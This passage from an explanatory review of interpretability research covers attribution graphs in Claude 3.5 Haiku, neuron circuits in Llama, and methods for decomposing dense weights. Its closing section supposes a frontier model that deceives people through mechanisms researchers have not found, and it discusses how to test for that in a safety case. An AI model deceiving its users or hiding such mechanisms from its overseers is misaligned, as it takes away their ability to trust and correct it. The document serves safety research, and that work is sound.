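Even if researchers could train larger sparse models, their circuits might be too big for people to read. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviours to be extremely large and complicated, and suggest that people may need AI systems to interpret them. They also allow that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

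### Findings from production models

Researchers can also study large models directly to test expectations drawn from small ones. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. To draw such a graph, researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, run the resulting model on one prompt, and estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

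One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had groups of features for Dallas and for Texas, and others that pushed the output towards a capital and towards "Austin". So the model seems to identify the state first and then its capital, rather than simply relying on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

Researchers could have guessed part of this from a small sparse model. The circuit that tracks a variable's type also works in two steps. One head attaches a name to a value, and another uses the name to retrieve the value. But both pieces of information are in the program, so the heads only have to move them. "Texas" isn't in the question about Dallas, so the large model has to recall it from its weights. A model trained only on Python is unlikely to learn facts about cities, though a sparse model trained on general text might.

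Attribution graphs also have limits. Gao and colleagues note that the original method doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the connections between features are too noisy to interpret except on a particular prompt. Their own circuits include the queries and keys and apply to a whole task. So a small sparse model might still help researchers interpret the attention steps that a graph of a production model leaves out.

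#### Curved representations of length

In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text. The model represents the length with points along a curve in activation space.

A curve can be useful because it lets a later neuron respond to one particular length, such as 40. If a model stores the length n in a single channel, the input that a later neuron gets from this channel can only rise or fall steadily as n grows, so it can't be highest at 40. The model could instead store n as a point on a circle, (cos wn, sin wn), with w small enough that the longest line doesn't go all the way round. A neuron that takes the dot product with the point for 40 then gets cos w(n − 40), which is highest when n is 40. The curve in a real model need not be a circle for this to work.

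Someone who expected a production model to count as the sparse Python models do would have looked for a straight line, because the sparse models' bracket-counting circuit stores depth as the size of a single channel. Gao and colleagues also found attention key channels in these models that keep growing as the text goes on, which makes heads favour recent tokens. A single channel may have been enough because the models never needed to pick out an exact length. But the sparsity constraint also favours a single channel, because a curve needs at least two channels and extra nonzero weights to fill them. The small dense networks that learned modular addition were a better guide here, because researchers had already found that they arrange numbers on circles.

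#### A shared workspace

In psychology, a global workspace is a store whose contents many specialised processes can use at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) proposes that the representations a language model can put into words have a similar role.

Researchers could hardly have got this idea from the Python models, which can't answer questions about their own internal states. Weight sparsity might also work against such an arrangement, since every component that reads from a shared channel uses up at least one nonzero weight. Still, a sparse model that could hold a conversation would be a good way to test the idea. Researchers could count the edges at each residual channel to see whether far more components read from a few channels than from the rest. They could then change those channels and see whether the model's reports about itself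 also change.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues question whether dense models are unreadable as they stand, a belief that forms part of the case for learning from sparse ones. Earlier comparisons had mostly used MLP layer outputs, where the layer's final weights have already mixed its neurons together. Arora's team used the neurons' activations before this mixing and needed about 100 times fewer units per circuit.

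They also used a better way to rank the neurons. The usual approach multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts by a gradient, but the gradient can be unreliable when it passes through many nonlinear steps. Their method, RelP, holds parts of these steps, such as the attention weights, fixed at their values on the prompt so that the rest is linear. They used this simplification only to choose the neurons, then tested the circuit on the original model.

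In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for verbs that agree with their subjects. Setting those neurons to their average values removed almost all of that preference. Circuits built from the features of a sparse autoencoder, which is an additional network, were no smaller.

A circuit with few neurons can still have too many connections to read. Starting with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the preference. These connections aren't single weights, so we can't compare this figure directly with the edge counts of sparse circuits. But it suggests that weight sparsity has an advantage when researchers want to follow the steps of a computation, not only find the neurons involved.

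The team also repeated the Dallas example in Llama. They traced 257 neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

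This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the neurons belong to the model itself and not to a transcoder that might misrepresent it. The match between the groups is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, already knowing which groups Lindsey's team had found. They also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

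### Taking dense weights apart

Other researchers try to break a dense model's weights into simpler pieces. If this works, they can study the dense model itself, without assuming that a separately trained sparse model resembles it.

#### Two sparse matrices in place of one dense one

Yan and colleagues replace a trained weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

A row of new units sits between the factors A and B, and each unit connects a few inputs to a few outputs. Suppose 100 inputs contribute to one quantity, which then affects 100 outputs. The original matrix needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 nonzero weights to represent this. If one of the new units represents the quantity, A and B together need only 100 + 100 = 200.

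Most matrices don't factor this neatly, so the method looks for the best approximation with a fixed number of nonzero weights. It minimises the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over activations h recorded from the model, so the largest errors fall in directions the model rarely uses. For one matrix in GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens were enough for a close match, while the comparison methods needed about a million.

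The number of connections fell because of the sparse factors, not because of the new units alone. When the team tried two exact factorisations with dense factors, the circuits needed more connections to preserve the same behaviour.

They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once. Errors accumulated across layers, and the loss was 3.90. Training the surviving weights further reduced it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, following Gao and colleagues' approach, had a loss of 3.45. The factored model needed 20.6 million tokens and the model trained from scratch needed 2.9 billion, though the first figure excludes GPT-2's original training data.

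The comparison shows that starting from a trained model can save a lot of computation, but not that the method can replace sparse training. Both models were only about 68% sparse, whereas 99.9% of the weights in Gao's sparsest models are zero. The further training also changed the strengths of the connections, though not their pattern, so the readable version may no longer work exactly as GPT-2 does.

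Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, but they replaced only one matrix. The result therefore doesn't show whether the errors would remain manageable if they replaced matrices in every layer.

#### Pieces that an adversary can switch off

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, put more weight on faithfulness. They write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

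W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, v_c, and writes to another, u_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. A second network estimates each piece's importance at each token as a number g from 0 to 1.

A piece with g = 1 has to stay fully on, but a piece with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between, and the model's output should hardly change. During training, an adversary looks for the settings that change the output most. Like the commenter's remedy for Drori's unfaithful circuits, this prevents pieces that cancel each other out from looking unimportant.

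The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 pieces, about 205 of which were important at any one token. With only the important pieces on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. An adversary with 20 steps to search for harmful settings of the unimportant pieces changed the predictions moderately (a KL of 0.83). With 160 steps, it changed them completely (a KL of 25.3). The researchers don't think complete resistance to the adversary would be desirable, but the pieces marked as unimportant can clearly still affect the model's predictions.

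*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a post about the paper of the same name, adds that the adversary seemed important for identifying which pieces affected the output. The post suggests that this casts some doubt on the faithfulness of circuits found by less adversarial methods. One case study covers closing brackets, so it is a natural comparison for the averaging circuit in the sparse Python model.

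#### Larger models

The adversarial method may be hard to extend to larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method, which requires each piece of a weight matrix to be active exactly when some feature of the model's activations is active. Their method also trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

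To measure readability, they showed a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, then asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They tested one matrix in each of three models:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 37% | 20% | 22% |

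The older method was therefore at or near chance on the two larger models. Rivals ran this test and used single matrices rather than a whole model, so better settings might improve the result. But Yan's team also had trouble with the method on single matrices, where it didn't get close enough to the original model's loss for a fair comparison of circuits.

Cao and colleagues found that the older method's training objectives had mixed or negative effects, and they got their better scores without the adversary. Those scores show that a person or a language model can describe the pieces, but not that the pieces pass the stricter test of faithfulness. They did test some pieces by intervention. Removing selected pieces from the matrix in Qwen-3-8B changed one chosen feature, relative to the others, 6.7 times as much as removing random pieces did.

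They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the known circuit that completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Some of the pieces they found were for repeated names, and others were for tokens that follow names. Removing one pair of query and key pieces largely suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid the repeated name. This is encouraging, but finding a circuit that researchers already know is easier than recognising a new one.

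None of the three methods has yet covered a whole model larger than GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Weight-sparse models could help test the methods before anyone applies them to larger models. Researchers could take a sparse model with no limit on its activations, like the one Yan's team trained, and rotate its residual stream. This would make the weights dense without changing the model's behavior. They could then check whether a decomposition recovers the original connections, which they would already know.

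### A sparse model of one behaviour

Gao and colleagues propose another way to learn about a frontier model without interpreting all of it. Researchers would choose one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking, and train a sparse model on examples of it, with bridges to the frontier model. The result could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

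Nobody seems to have published an attempt. The bridge experiments so far have tested quotes and colons in four-layer models, so refusal in a modestly sized open model would be a sensible next step. Refusal is easier to study than deception because people can usually tell from an answer whether the model has refused. To call an answer deceptive, they also need evidence that the model had information contradicting it.

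A narrow set of examples would give the sparse model less text to predict, but the activations to translate would be just as large. Suppose a frontier model has 100 layers and a residual stream of 10,000 channels, and the sparse model has 100,000 channels. Each bridge would need two matrices of a billion weights each. With a bridge before every attention and MLP block, the 200 bridges would have 400 billion weights, not counting the sparse model. Researchers could bridge fewer layers, but they would have less evidence that the two models take the same steps between bridges.

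Narrow examples also make shortcuts more likely. If every harmful request in the training text mentions poison or explosives, and no harmless request does, the sparse model could learn to refuse whenever those words appear, while the frontier model refuses based on what the user is trying to do. The two models would agree on every example, just as Drori's two gender rules agreed on all his original prompts. To discourage this shortcut, the training text would need harmless questions about storing rat poison and harmful requests that contain no alarming words.

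A safety case also has to rule out mechanisms that the researchers haven't found. Suppose they identify a circuit for deception in the sparse model and remove the corresponding directions from the frontier model. If the frontier model still deceives people on 5% of the test prompts, it must have some other way to do so. If it stops, that is better evidence, but it may have another mechanism that none of the prompts activated. Supporters would therefore need to show that the sparse model accounts for nearly all of the behaviour, including in situations unlike those in its training text.

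The method has to improve on ordinary testing. If a model shows no deception in 30,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that it deceives in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 cases, provided that future cases resemble the trials. A sparse circuit would be worth the effort if it could predict failures in cases that don't resemble the trials. Researchers could use the circuit to predict which new kinds of prompt should cause deception, then run the frontier model on those prompts. They should also compare these predictions with those of a simple classifier trained on the frontier model's activations, since the classifier is much easier to build. If it predicts the failures equally well, the sparse model has added little to the safety case.
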